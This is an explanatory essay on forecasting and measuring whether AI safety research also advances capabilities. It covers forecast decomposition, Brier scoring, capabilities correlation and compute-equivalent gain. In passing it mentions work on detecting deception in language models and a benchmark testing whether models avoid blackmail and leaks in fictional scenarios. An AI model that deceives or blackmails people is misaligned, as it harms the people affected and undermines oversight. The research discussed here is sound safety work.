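# Forecasting whether AI safety research will also advance AI capabilities

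## Why spillover has to be judged before the research begins

AI safety research is technical work meant to make artificial intelligence systems less dangerous. Researchers test models for harmful abilities, train them to refuse dangerous requests, look for signs of deception, and try to work out what happens inside a neural network when it produces an answer. Some methods that make a model safer also make it better at ordinary tasks such as reasoning or writing code. This side effect is called capability spillover. Some authors call it a "capabilities externality", after the economists' word for an effect on people outside a transaction.

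A company that sells AI models may see spillover as a benefit, while people who think AI is already advancing too fast see it as a harm. A government may welcome it at home but worry about it in other countries. An estimate of spillover is useful to all of them, especially before anyone has done the research.

### Three models

A model's general capabilities are how well it does on typical tasks that involve knowledge, reasoning, coding and taking actions. Researchers usually measure them with a set of standard tests, or benchmarks. A safety metric, such as the share of attacks that a model withstands, is a number meant to track one safety property.

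*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) uses three models to show that safety can improve with or without a gain in general capabilities. Model A is the baseline. Model B does better than A on the safety metric but no better on general capabilities. Model C does better than A on both. For illustration, A might score 60 for safety and 70 for general capabilities, B 75 and 70, and C 75 and 80. The ten-point gain in general capabilities from A to C is spillover if the safety research caused it. If the team also trained C on more data, some of those points are not spillover.

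B and C are equal on the safety metric, but Hendrycks and Mazeika think it is a mistake to rank them as equals. They don't regard capabilities as bad in themselves. A more capable model can avoid more errors, but it can also do more damage if someone misuses it or people lose control of it. The extra ten points might therefore make the world safer or less safe, so B is the clearer improvement.

Some safety metrics also go up anyway as models get better. Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted the accuracy of image classifiers against how well they detect anomalies, meaning inputs unlike the ones they trained on. Among ordinary classifiers, the more accurate ones tended to be better at this too, but it was also possible to improve anomaly detection without much change in accuracy. If ordinary models that score 80 for general capabilities usually score 75 for safety, then model C is no safer than ordinary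 capabilities work would have made it.

A project's label doesn't determine which kind of model it will produce. For example, Hendrycks and Mazeika split truthfulness into accuracy (giving right answers), calibration (being confident only as often as one is right) and honesty. Work on accuracy plainly adds to general capabilities, so they advise safety researchers to work on the other two. Training on what users like has a similar problem, since users like smarter models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people prefer, is a common example of spillover.

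Some researchers argue that certain long-term safety problems can only be studied once models are more capable, so safety research has to advance capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that plenty of neglected safety problems can be studied already, and that the rest of the field will advance capabilities in any case. I think their second point also weakens the objection to safety research that advances capabilities, because a safety team changes little by making an advance that others were about to make.

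### Who decides, and what they know

A funder usually has to decide before anyone else, with the least information. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) is an example. The grant-maker, since renamed Coefficient Giving, expected to spend about $40 million in five months on technical safety research across 21 areas. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, and Open Philanthropy expected to answer within two weeks. For small grants, a fuller plan and a short video call would probably be enough for a decision. An applicant can name a problem and sketch a method in 300 words, but can't report the results of a project that will typically take between six months and two years.

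Funders can still screen for capabilities work at this stage. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) did this in its 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*. Its rule, quoted in the forum post *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, excluded proposals that raise safety "primarily as a downstream effect" of better scores on standard measures such as accuracy. A reviewer can apply this rule to a few pages of text. It excludes projects that build a more accurate model and justify it by saying that accuracy is good for safety. Projects that work on a real safety problem and also make the model more accurate still pass, and these harder cases need a forecast.

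Next a laboratory has to decide whether to start. By now it has a plan, a model to try it on and perhaps the results of a small trial, and it can still stop without losing much. In a company that trains its own leading models, this may be the last chance to prevent spillover entirely, because colleagues can use a helpful technique in the next model even if it is never published.

An institute can share research with a partner at almost any point. Two institutes may plan a project together from the first day, or one may give the other a finished method. Each knows who its partner is and what it intends to share, but much less about what the partner can already do or how else the partner might use the material.

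By the time they publish, researchers can measure how much their method improves its safety metric and how much it improves some correlate of general capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika ask for both figures. Even then, nobody knows what other groups will build on the result. A method that adds one point to the capabilities measure today might add ten once somebody combines it with a larger model.

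Publication is also the step that nobody can undo. AI researchers commonly post their papers on arXiv, a public server. According to its help page, *Withdrawing an article*, authors can delete a submission only until arXiv announces it. After that, they can only add a new version marked as withdrawn, and anyone can still open the full text of the old one. bioRxiv, a similar server for biology, also keeps withdrawn manuscripts online, according to its *Preprint withdrawals* (2023). It adds "Withdrawn:" to their titles so that people who find them through outside search engines and indexes will see their status.

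Both servers have a decent reason for this, since a scientific record with missing papers is hard to trust. Deleting the file would not help much anyway, because a reader who has understood a method no longer needs the paper. Authors who hold a paper back, by contrast, can still decide to publish it later.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in the life of a technology, people can still steer it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Later they can see the harms, but by then "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Safety research follows the same sequence. A funder who has read a 300-word description of a project can stop it with one email, but has almost no evidence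 for doing so. Two years later the evidence exists, but the method has already been developed.

Collingridge wanted better prediction, but as Genus and Stirling explain, he also wanted people to prefer decisions they could correct. He called the cost of remedying a mistaken decision its control cost. Where nobody knows that cost in advance, he favoured options with low fixed costs, because a mistake then wastes less. A small first grant with a review after three months fits this advice, but publication doesn't, because it can't be undone. He also thought people might learn enough from similar past decisions to avoid big mistakes, even while they poorly understood the new technology. In his view, competition between firms or states makes all of this harder because it narrows the options and makes people less willing to question their current path.

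The dilemma is less severe than its starkest version implies, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article on the UCLA Law Review's website that reviews some forty years of managing mainly environmental and safety risks. One reason is that a new technology may cause harm through a familiar mechanism. A new factory process, for example, still gives off known pollutants, whose effects regulators can work out. The same may be true of spillover. Even when a training method is new, researchers may already have a fair idea of what happens when a model learns more from each example.

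The article treats risks from research itself as a special case. It discusses the first recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s, later work on making lethal influenza viruses spread between mammals, and particle colliders that a few experts thought could conceivably destroy the Earth. These were the risks people understood least, and specialists disagreed about whether there was any risk worth assessing. But control was unusually strong, because funders could refuse money and reviewers could attach conditions. Both lines of biological research came under a moratorium, and the DNA work later went ahead under tighter laboratory rules.

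That is somewhat encouraging for anyone who hopes to judge safety projects at the proposal stage. But the article concedes that the good outcomes may have been luck, and it lists AI among the technologies defined too loosely for regulators to target easily. In its examples, public funders had the most influence, whereas AI companies do much safety research with their own money. The article expects public agencies' decisions to sway private researchers, but that seems doubtful among companies racing to release the next model.

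### Two worries between rival states

Governments also face the problem that a research partner may be a rival. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, although most American work in the field has no foreign co-author.

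*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes some safety research as an "area of mutual interest", because an AI accident in one country can hurt everyone and certain safety advances give a competitor very little. It compares this with Boeing and Airbus, which compete in selling aircraft but cooperate on safety information and standards. This case for cooperation depends on forecasting spillover, since someone has to judge how much a piece of research would help a competitor before the sharing starts.

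Before rating four areas of research by the risks of sharing them, Bucknall and colleagues distinguish two ways joint work could have unwelcome effects on capabilities. It might advance the global frontier, meaning the best that any AI system in the world can do. A state could object to that even if both sides gained equally, because it wanted the gains for itself or thought the new capability dangerous no matter who had it. Joint work might also help one rival more than the other. This mainly worries whoever is ahead, since their lead can shrink even if the frontier doesn't move.

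A project can carry one of these risks without much of the other. Suppose two countries jointly write a general software package for running safety experiments. Developers could also use it to speed up capabilities work, which may advance the frontier, though perhaps only slightly because much similar software already exists. But both countries would have the package. Bucknall and colleagues add that a shared system makes it easier for each side to notice the other's progress, so a large and undetected advantage for one of them is unlikely.

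Sharing elicitation techniques can help a rival without advancing the frontier. These techniques draw the best possible performance out of a model, and testers use them to find out whether it has dangerous abilities. For example, telling a language model to "think step by step" improved results on many tasks. If the leading country gave a rival a newer trick of this kind so that both could run the same tests, the rival's systems may well improve, but the best system in the world would not, because its owner already had the trick. Bucknall and colleagues therefore regard evaluation research as unlikely to advance the frontier directly, but they single out the sharing of elicitation techniques as sensitive.

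### Ways of estimating spillover

An ex ante forecast is an estimate of spillover made before the research has produced results. There are four main ways to make one. The one that requires the fewest resources is a structural heuristic, a rule that predicts spillover from what a method does, such as whether it improves something developers already try to improve. A forecaster can also look for a reference class, a set of past safety techniques similar enough to the new one that their outcomes can serve as a starting estimate. A third option is expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities or estimates from specialists and combining them. Finally, a team can run a pilot measurement, a small early experiment to measure a method's effect on both safety and general capabilities.

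Ex post measures of spillover can be applied only after the research has produced results or others have used them. Capabilities correlation is how closely the ranking of many models on a safety benchmark matches their ranking on general capabilities. Compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to match the improvement from a technique. Counterfactual acceleration is how much earlier a capability arrives because of the research. Estimating it always involves some guesswork, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the research.

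## What a forecast of spillover has to state

Reviewers can learn from their forecasts only if they give a number in answer to a question that someone can settle on a fixed date. A reviewer asked whether a safety proposal will advance capabilities can always answer "possibly", and nobody can show that the answer was wrong, because almost any technical work on AI might help somebody build a better model some day.

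### The parts of a forecast

Suppose a team wants to find the activity inside a language model that accompanies deception and use it to build a detector. For the project to make any capability arrive sooner, the method has to work, developers have to find a way to use it to make models better at ordinary tasks, and they have to adopt it. They might use the same technique to spot where a model's reasoning goes wrong. A forecaster can assign a probability to each step. The probabilities below are invented.

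| Part | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Success | What is the chance that the method works? | 0.3 |
| Use for capabilities | If it works, what is the chance that it can also improve general capabilities? | 0.4 |
| Uptake | If it can, what is the chance that a leading developer uses it that way? | 0.5 |
| Size of the gain | How much better does the developer's model become? | 3 points on agreed benchmarks |
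| Counterfactual acceleration | How much earlier does a named capability arrive than it would have without the project? | 2 months |
| Time horizon | By when does all this have to happen? | Within five years |

The second answer depends on which routes to capabilities count. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, 2023) describes three routes for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a neural network carries out. A finding might improve a model directly, give capabilities researchers an idea, or provide tools that speed up their experiments. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no case of direct improvement, but two capabilities papers had cited Anthropic's work on induction heads, the parts of a language model that continue patterns from earlier in a text, as a core motivation. A forecaster who counts only direct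 improvement would score both cases as "no spillover".

A forecast also has to state its time horizon. Developers can try out a training trick within weeks, but other ideas may pass through several papers before they reach a leading model. A forecaster can therefore give a 2% chance of spillover within the next year and a 10% chance within the next decade without contradiction.

The size of a capability gain is easy to confuse with the acceleration it causes. Benchmark points and compute-equivalent gain both measure the size, but neither measures how long the rest of the field would have taken to make the same gain. For example, a technique might improve models as much as four months of ordinary progress, when another group would have found it six months later. A capability otherwise due in five months would then arrive in one, but a capability due in a year would still take a year, because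 developers would have had the technique by then anyway. This ignores knock-on effects, such as researchers using the better models to work faster. The forecaster therefore has to state which capability would arrive sooner, and by how many months.

A project proposal, *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, also estimates that somebody else would do the same work about six months later. Its author thinks this is the best argument for not worrying much about spillover, having avoided ambitious capabilities projects and always seen someone else carry out the idea soon afterwards. But the author knew of nobody who had studied the question systematically, and suspected that researchers believed the argument partly because they wanted to continue their work.

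The proposal limits the argument to mainstream machine learning, where many groups pursue the same ideas. An unusual safety project may have no close rival. If its method helps capabilities, other groups might otherwise have needed years to find it, so a more original project could speed up capabilities more.

### Averages and rare large cases

The chance that a working method is usable for capabilities and that a developer takes it up is 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. The average acceleration is then

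0.3 × 0.2 × 2 months = 0.12 months,

which is less than four days.

If there is also a 1% chance that the project leads to something much bigger and brings the capability forward by 24 months, that adds 0.01 × 24, or 0.24 months, twice as much as the ordinary case. The average rises to 0.36 months, about eleven days, and two thirds of that comes from an outcome that a forecaster could easily have left out.

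Hobbhahn and Chan think most research findings change very little, while a few, like the original paper on the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), change the whole field. They give the example of superposition, in which a network seems to represent more concepts than it has neurons. A breakthrough in understanding it might make language models far easier to inspect, but it might also cut the computation transformers need by a factor of ten. They warn researchers who have published five minor results without harm not to conclude that a major one will be harmless too. If each result had a 1% chance of a large effect, five harmless results in a row would still occur about 95% of the time.

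An average of eleven days is an odd number to plan with, because no project will produce it, and in 93% of cases the example project accelerates nothing. The average is also very sensitive to the chance of the rare case, which is the part people know least about. Raising that chance from 1% to 2% adds 0.24 months, as much as raising the chance of the ordinary case from 6% to 18%. Few people can tell a 1% risk from a 2% risk by intuition, but the difference matters more here than most of the figures in the table.

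A yes-or-no forecast does not show the rare case. The forecaster should give a 7% chance that the project will bring the capability forward by at least a month. A second project with a 7% chance of a two-month advance, and otherwise no effect, would get the same answer, although its average advance is only 0.14 months. A third project with a 50% chance of a half-month advance would get 0%, although its average is 0.25 months. Adding a yes-or-no question with a threshold of a year would separate the first project from the other two.

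Multiplying can also go wrong when the parts depend on each other. Suppose a quarter of the methods that work do so brilliantly: developers take up half of these, and each one they take up saves five months. Developers take up only a tenth of the rest, and each of those saves one month. Across all working methods, the average uptake is still 0.2 and the average saving still two months, so the sum above gives 0.12 months. But the methods with large savings are also the ones that developers take up. The correct average is

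0.3 × (0.25 × 0.5 × 5 + 0.75 × 0.1 × 1) = 0.21 months,

nearly twice as much. To avoid this mistake, the forecaster should estimate the saving only for methods that developers adopt, which here is 3.5 months.

### Which gains count

People may agree on every number and still disagree about whether spillover has happened. In January 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in an interview that people speak of capabilities and alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) as separate directions, when "they're almost the same thing". Commenters on the *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety* argued at length about this remark.

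One commenter, who had done early research on human feedback, agreed that much safety work also makes AI more useful, but thought it would be a bad idea to avoid such work. Hendrycks replied that plenty of topics improve safety without spillover, including most work on robustness against attacks and, so far, on honesty. The commenter disagreed, arguing that unreliability keeps companies from using machine learning in many products, and that a company like Google can hardly deploy a model that confidently says false things. The commenter concluded that work fixing either problem has "capabilities externalities", at least in the sense that it makes products more valuable.

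Hendrycks, who posts on the forum as Dan H, answered in *All of Dan H's Comments + Replies*: "I do not equate general capabilities with making something more valuable." He did count efficiency and carrying out clear instructions as general capabilities, since they help with almost any task. In computer vision, he mainly measured general capabilities by accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, because models that do well on it tend to do well on many other tasks. Training a classifier to withstand attacks usually lowers its ImageNet accuracy. He added that if such training ever became the best way to raise accuracy, many capabilities researchers would start working on it, and safety researchers should move to something else.

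In the same exchange, the commenter complained that people seemed to use "capabilities" for anything that makes AI more valuable in the short term, and called this wider definition "really fuzzy". The commenter argued that avoiding spillover in this sense means giving up most safety work that solves a problem people actually have.

Suppose a project trains a chatbot to admit when it doesn't know something, without changing its knowledge or reasoning. A forecaster might give a 5% chance that the method raises the chatbot's score on a set of general benchmarks by two points. If a company has held back a medical assistant because the chatbot bluffs, the same forecaster might also give a 70% chance that the method leads to a new product within two years. The project would then have very little spillover under Hendrycks's definition but be among the worst under the wider one, even though the forecaster's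 beliefs about the world are the same in both cases.

Hendrycks grants that safer systems are easier to sell and that this could bring dangerous AI sooner, but he thinks the effect is very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. ChatGPT is an awkward case for this view, because he blamed an alignment team's work on training models to follow instructions for making ChatGPT arrive far earlier, which made Google compete harder and brought billions of dollars into the race. Much of that harm came through a popular product. According to Altman, the underlying model had been available to outside developers for about ten months before OpenAI built ChatGPT, so the release changed what the public and investors knew more than what the best models could do. The commenter put most of the blame on how OpenAI released it. Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant much earlier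 and used it for research without causing a stir.

The two effects therefore need separate forecasts. Benchmarks can settle whether general capabilities improved. Product value affects the pace of AI only indirectly, when revenue or excitement leads to more funding for research and computing power, so anyone worried about that pace needs a separate probability for this step. A company that only wants to know whether a project will pay for itself can stop at product value.

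The commenter also roughly estimated that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about spillover, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. Over ten years, that is at most about five weeks for all their work combined. Three or four projects like the invented one, at 0.36 months (eleven days) each, would add up to that much, so if the commenter is right, 0.36 months is far too high for a typical project. But the estimate rests on general reasoning about crowded research and the importance of computing power, and the commenter advised people to look at the facts of each case.

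Forecasters also need to agree on which research to credit for an advance. When challenged about interpretability, Dan H asked for one substantial advance in the best models that interpretability had decisively influenced, and said its record showed "pretty much zero capabilities externalities". A reply pointed to Hyena, a proposed alternative to part of the transformer, whose paper cites the work on induction heads. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* goes further and credits sustained study of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates words to one another, with "numerous fundamental improvements". Much of that study was informal, and the people who did it may never have thought of it as safety research. Forecasters will find a long record of spillover from interpretability if they count that study, but very little if they count only work by safety teams.

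### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster who has made these choices can write a question that someone else could settle. One example is "By 31 December 2031, will at least one of the five developers with the highest-scoring models confirm that it trains with this method, and will the method raise a fixed test model's score on the agreed benchmarks by at least two points?"

The usual way to grade the answers is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. Let *p* be the forecast probability, and let *o* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Then

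Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

and lower is better. Someone who says 7% scores 0.0049 if nothing happens and 0.8649 if the event occurs. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. Over many forecasts, one takes the average.

A forecaster who gives a project a 7% chance of spillover gets a Brier score of 0.8649 if spillover occurs, on a scale where 0 is best and 1 is worst. That poor score doesn't show the forecast was wrong, because events with a probability of 7% should happen about seven times in a hundred. If 100 projects finish and seven cause spillover, a forecaster who said 7% each time averages 0.0651, compared with 0.07 for one who said 0% and 0.118 for one who said 30%. Judged on any one of the seven spillover cases alone, the 30% forecaster would seem the best of the three, despite having the worst average. A single case of spillover can prove a forecast wrong only if the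 forecast was 0%.

The Brier score also gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. If the true chance is *q*, someone who says *p* instead can expect to score worse by (*p* − *q*)², so the best answer is *q*. For rare events this penalty is tiny. Saying 1% when the true chance is 2% worsens the expected score by only 0.0001, but in the earlier example the same mistake would leave out 0.24 months of acceleration. Reliably showing which of two forecasters was right about such a risk would take about a thousand finished projects, so a good Brier score is weak evidence that someone can judge the rare cases that matter most.

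Some forecasts are never scored. If a funder turns down a project because reviewers expect spillover, nobody finds out whether the reviewers were right, and the record fills up with projects that looked fairly harmless. Developers may also use a method without telling anyone. Forecasters can check success and benchmark gains much more directly than counterfactual acceleration, for which they can at best predict what an agreed panel will later estimate.

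### Can anyone foresee spillover?

Some researchers doubt that any of this can work for research that aims at understanding neural networks. Hobbhahn and Chan themselves say it is often hard to predict whether a publication will help capabilities more than alignment. They also asked several people for their views, and one of them, who appears only as "Lucius", supplies the main premise of a stronger argument. A comment below the post adds the rest. In full, it runs:

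1. Whatever helps people understand a network helps them both to make it safe and to make it more capable.
2. Some insights may help one purpose more than the other, but the balance depends on what people later do with them.
3. Often people learn what they can do with an insight only years after its publication.
4. So nobody can pick out in advance the insights that favour safety.

To explain the first premise, Lucius suggests that researchers may need to understand language models well enough to detect deception reliably that they could write one by hand in C code, without training, that performs about as well as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. People who understood that much could probably also build far better models, since developers found the current designs largely by guesswork. The comment below the post compares this with quantum mechanics, where the same theory applies to both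 reactors and bombs.

Lucius is probably Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher who has raised a similar worry about making AI models better at careful research. He asks what would stop people from using the improved models to speed up capabilities work as much as safety work.

The history of the field gives the first premise little support so far. Hobbhahn and Chan note that most capability advances came from broad ideas and trial and error, with little detailed understanding of networks. Lucius reasonably replies that interpretability had not helped capabilities by 2023 because it was still very bad. Weak tools would produce no spillover whether or not the premise is true, so their record can't settle whether it is true.

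Another commenter doubted that such spillover happens by accident. They argued that many people try very hard to get more out of training and find it difficult, so research with a different aim is unlikely to succeed. Someone replied that the scientists who first studied nuclear fission weren't working on weapons either. Fission shows that a large accidental effect is possible, but a forecaster also needs to know how many other lines of physics research had no such effect.

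Even if all three premises are true, they only rule out forecasting the balance between safety and capabilities for a single insight. The size of the spillover may still be predictable. The comment describes the two benefits as roughly proportional, and Hobbhahn and Chan also think this is likely. If so, anyone who can estimate how much an interpretability method will help safety can also estimate how much it will help capabilities.

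It may also be possible to predict spillover for a kind of research even when it isn't possible for a single project. An insurer knows that young drivers crash more often without knowing which of them will crash. Despite their doubts about prediction, Hobbhahn and Chan rank kinds of interpretability work by risk. They consider foundational insights the most dangerous because they can change how developers design or train models. They see less risk in detection methods such as probing, which tests whether a network's internal activity carries information about a concept, and very little in projects that add another example of a known finding.

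Suppose that half of a funder's 100 projects are foundational, with a 12% chance of spillover each, and half are detection work, with a 2% chance each. A reviewer who can't tell the projects apart within each group should still expect six cases of spillover from the first group and one from the second. Giving every project a 7% chance would produce an average Brier score of 0.0651. Using the two group figures would improve the score only to 0.0626, but the funder would know which group needs more of its reviewers' time.

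Hobbhahn and Chan's ranking is based on their own judgement and very few cases. A funder could test it by writing down the probability that a project of each kind will help developers build more capable models, then checking some years later how many of each kind did.

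## What can be measured once results exist

A funder who writes down such probabilities needs a way to check them later. There are five main measures of whether a finished piece of safety research caused spillover. They can give different results for the same technique, so the funder has to specify in the forecast which one will be used to check it.

### The same model with and without the technique

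The simplest check is to apply the technique to only one of two copies of a model and compare their scores on general benchmarks. Any gain over the other copy is spillover, as long as the copies are alike in everything else. If the technique involves training on another hundred million words, researchers have to train the other copy on the same amount of ordinary text.

A team can do this as soon as the technique runs, and no other measure isolates the technique's effect so directly. But the result holds for one model, at one size, with whatever other techniques that model already uses. For example, the developers of AlphaCode, a Google DeepMind system that writes programs for coding contests, added six techniques to a model one after another. The share of problems it solved went from 6.7% to 6.6%, 7.7%, 6.8%, 10.6%, 12.4% and finally 12.2%, according to figures collected in *AI capabilities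 can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023). The third technique, which labelled the training examples with tags and ratings, seemed to lower the share by 0.9 points, and the fourth raised it by 3.8. These figures don't show whether the fourth would have helped as much without the third. Some of the smaller changes may also be due to chance.

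How much a method improves capabilities can also depend on the size of the model. Davidson and colleagues report that asking a model to reason step by step usually helps large models more than small ones. A safety team that tests its method only on a small model could therefore miss capability gains in large models, where they matter most.

Researchers don't always keep the model fixed. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) describe how early work on making image classifiers withstand blurred or noisy pictures proposed metrics that controlled for capabilities, but later work moved away from them. They expect the same shift whenever a safety metric becomes popular and using a better model is the easiest way to improve the score. A company that announces a safer new model has usually changed the size, data and training method together, so its figures can't show the effect of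 any one technique.

### Capabilities correlation

Often the only evidence is a list of safety scores for many finished models. Ren and colleagues used a three-step method to test how far such scores merely reflect general capabilities.

They began with a benchmark matrix, a table with a row for each model and a column for each capabilities benchmark. For chat models, it had 26 rows and 12 columns, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1 so that benchmarks with more spread-out scores wouldn't count for more.

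Next they reduced each row to a single number. The first principal component of the matrix is the set of weights, one for each benchmark, that makes the models' weighted totals differ as much as possible (the squares of the weights must add up to 1). If *B* is the matrix and *w* this set of weights, then

capabilities score of model *i* = (*Bw*)ᵢ

If there were only two benchmarks and their scores tended to rise together, both weights would be about 0.71. A model with rescaled scores of 1.2 and 0.8 would have a capabilities score of 0.71 × 1.2 + 0.71 × 0.8, or about 1.4. In the real data, Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, Llama-2 7B −1.86 and Qwen-1.5 0.5B −7.56. The capabilities score accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models.

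Finally they ranked the models by capabilities score and again by a safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings. The Spearman correlation does this. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and there are *n* models without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for capabilities and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 for safety. The squared differences in rank add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80%. The correlation can range from −100% for opposite rankings to 100% for identical ones.

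For comparison, Ren and colleagues note that the capabilities benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and that scores on the mathematics parts of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. They treat correlations below 40% as low. MT-Bench, which laboratories have used to measure alignment, is a set of 80 conversations that a language model grades for how well the answers would please people. Its scores correlated with capabilities at 78.7%, so it ranked these models much as a capabilities test would.

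I think the 67.5% yardstick is a little too low, because it is a correlation between single benchmarks, whereas MT-Bench's 78.7% is a correlation with a score built from twelve. That score captures 70.8% of the variation in the twelve benchmarks, so it must correlate at roughly 84% with a typical one (0.84² is about 0.708). MT-Bench therefore falls slightly below an ordinary capabilities benchmark, though it is still far above 40%.

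The correlation describes a benchmark across many models, and it can be misleading about a single technique. The Brier score, which grades forecasters, can also grade a model's confidence in its answers. Across chat models, it correlated at 95.5% with accuracy on a general knowledge test, because it combines how well confidence matches accuracy with a second term that shrinks as a very accurate model improves. If a technique corrects one model's overconfidence without changing any of its answers, the model's Brier score improves but its accuracy stays the same. A forecaster who took the 95.5% as a sign of spillover would be wrong about that technique. Ren and colleagues recommend measuring calibration error alone, which correlated with accuracy at only 20.1%.

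Release dates can also distort the correlation. Newer models are usually more capable and have had more safety training, so the two would rise together even if neither affected the other. If developers started removing knowledge of weapons from their best models, for example, a benchmark of such knowledge could go from a negative capabilities correlation to a positive one without any change in the questions. Anyone could also lower a benchmark's correlation by adding weak models with heavy safety training to the list of models tested.

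The link with dates is strong. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 between capability and release date across 757 models. Suppose a safety benchmark correlates at 0.80 with release date and 0.70 with capabilities. The standard way to remove the influence of date from the second figure starts by subtracting the product of the two date correlations:

0.70 − 0.88 × 0.80 = −0.004

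Correcting for release date leaves almost no link between capability and safety, but this correction may remove too much. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) applies a similar correction to capabilities benchmarks and points out that release date also reflects real progress in data and training methods. If greater capability makes models safer, the correction would hide part of that effect.

The figures in *Safetywashing* are from 2024, and the measures have probably changed since then. On a public leaderboard from July 2026, Zhu found an average correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks, and a first principal component that captured 79.4% of the variation. This isn't a strict replication, because the benchmarks were different and several tested paid professional work.

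The closest later study of safety benchmarks is *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), which ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed 48 of them. The benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capabilities benchmarks than with each other. The correlation with capabilities was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour, so more capable models tended to do worse. The findings held for models released before and after October 2024, which is good evidence that the problem persisted beyond the models of 2024.

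Desai and colleagues also found that two benchmarks tended to rank models alike if a language model graded the answers to both. This predicted similar rankings better than whether the benchmarks were meant to measure the same thing. A safety benchmark may therefore have a low capabilities correlation partly because of how its answers are graded.

The choice of models can change the result even more. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, gave models records of AI agents' actions and asked which were unsafe. The share of harmless records that a model correctly judged safe correlated at 0.85 with its general knowledge across the first nine models, but at only 0.16 across 20. Another test measured how well models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. Its correlation with capability was −0.44 across 21 models and −0.16 across 40, although that change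 could be chance. Among models from the same developer, the correlations between capability and safety averaged near zero. Differences between companies' training therefore seem to matter a lot, and a correlation from a dozen models deserves little trust.

Researchers don't agree on which benchmarks measure safety. Ren and colleagues tested Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, as an alignment benchmark, and found a 62.1% correlation between its scores and models' general capabilities. *PropensityBench* (2025) uses the same leaderboard, now called LMArena, as its measure of general capability, and reports a correlation of about 0.10 between that measure and how often models avoid unsafe actions.

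### Compute-equivalent gain

A three-point gain on a mathematics test may be a very different achievement from a three-point gain on a reading test. To compare such gains, Davidson and colleagues convert them into training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Compute is a sensible unit because it predicts capabilities well. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 96.5% between compute and capabilities for the 2024 models before chat training.

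The calculation has four steps:

1. Train a model with compute *C*, as efficiently as possible, and measure its performance without the technique.
2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same compute and the technique.
3. Estimate *C*′, the compute at which a model without the technique would do equally well.
4. Divide *C*′ by *C*. The result is the compute-equivalent gain.

The third step is the hard one, because few people can afford to train a much larger model just to make the comparison. A common shortcut is to assume that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. If it adds *s* points and the technique adds *g*, then

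compute-equivalent gain = 10^(*g*/*s*)

If a technique adds 3 points on a test where ten times the compute adds 6, the developer would have needed 10^(3/6), or about 3.2, times the compute to get the same improvement without the technique.

Davidson and colleagues made this kind of estimate for process supervision, in which people check each step of a model's solution rather than only the final answer. Ren and colleagues note that "scalable oversight", the name of a branch of safety research, increasingly refers to such feedback. Process supervision raised a mathematics score by 8 points. A model with about 200 times the compute had scored 20 points higher, so the gain was equivalent to multiplying compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

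A high figure can also mean that extra compute does little to raise scores on that test. If ten times the compute added only 1 point, the same 3-point technique would have a compute-equivalent gain of 1,000. For one combination of techniques on a mathematics benchmark, the shortcut gave 1,200,000, and Davidson and colleagues say that some of their estimates of this kind seem implausibly high. When they could, they relied on a safer method, comparing a small model that uses the technique with a larger one that doesn't. If the small model scores higher, the gain is at least the ratio of the larger model's compute to the smaller model's.

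Davidson and colleagues' estimates for InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 on human demonstrations and then with RLHF, vary widely with the test used. The compute-equivalent gain was more than 3,900 when people judged how well the model followed instructions and more than 130 on three language benchmarks, but there was no gain on many other benchmarks. Davidson and colleagues consider the 3,900 too optimistic because the training aimed to please human judges. A forecast of "a compute-equivalent gain of at least 2" would have been right on some of these tests and wrong on others, so forecasts need to specify the test.

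The gain can also change with the amount of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older network design. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. If a safety technique behaves like this, a measurement on small models will badly underestimate its spillover in large ones. However, most of the smaller improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested seemed to give the same gain at every model size they tried.

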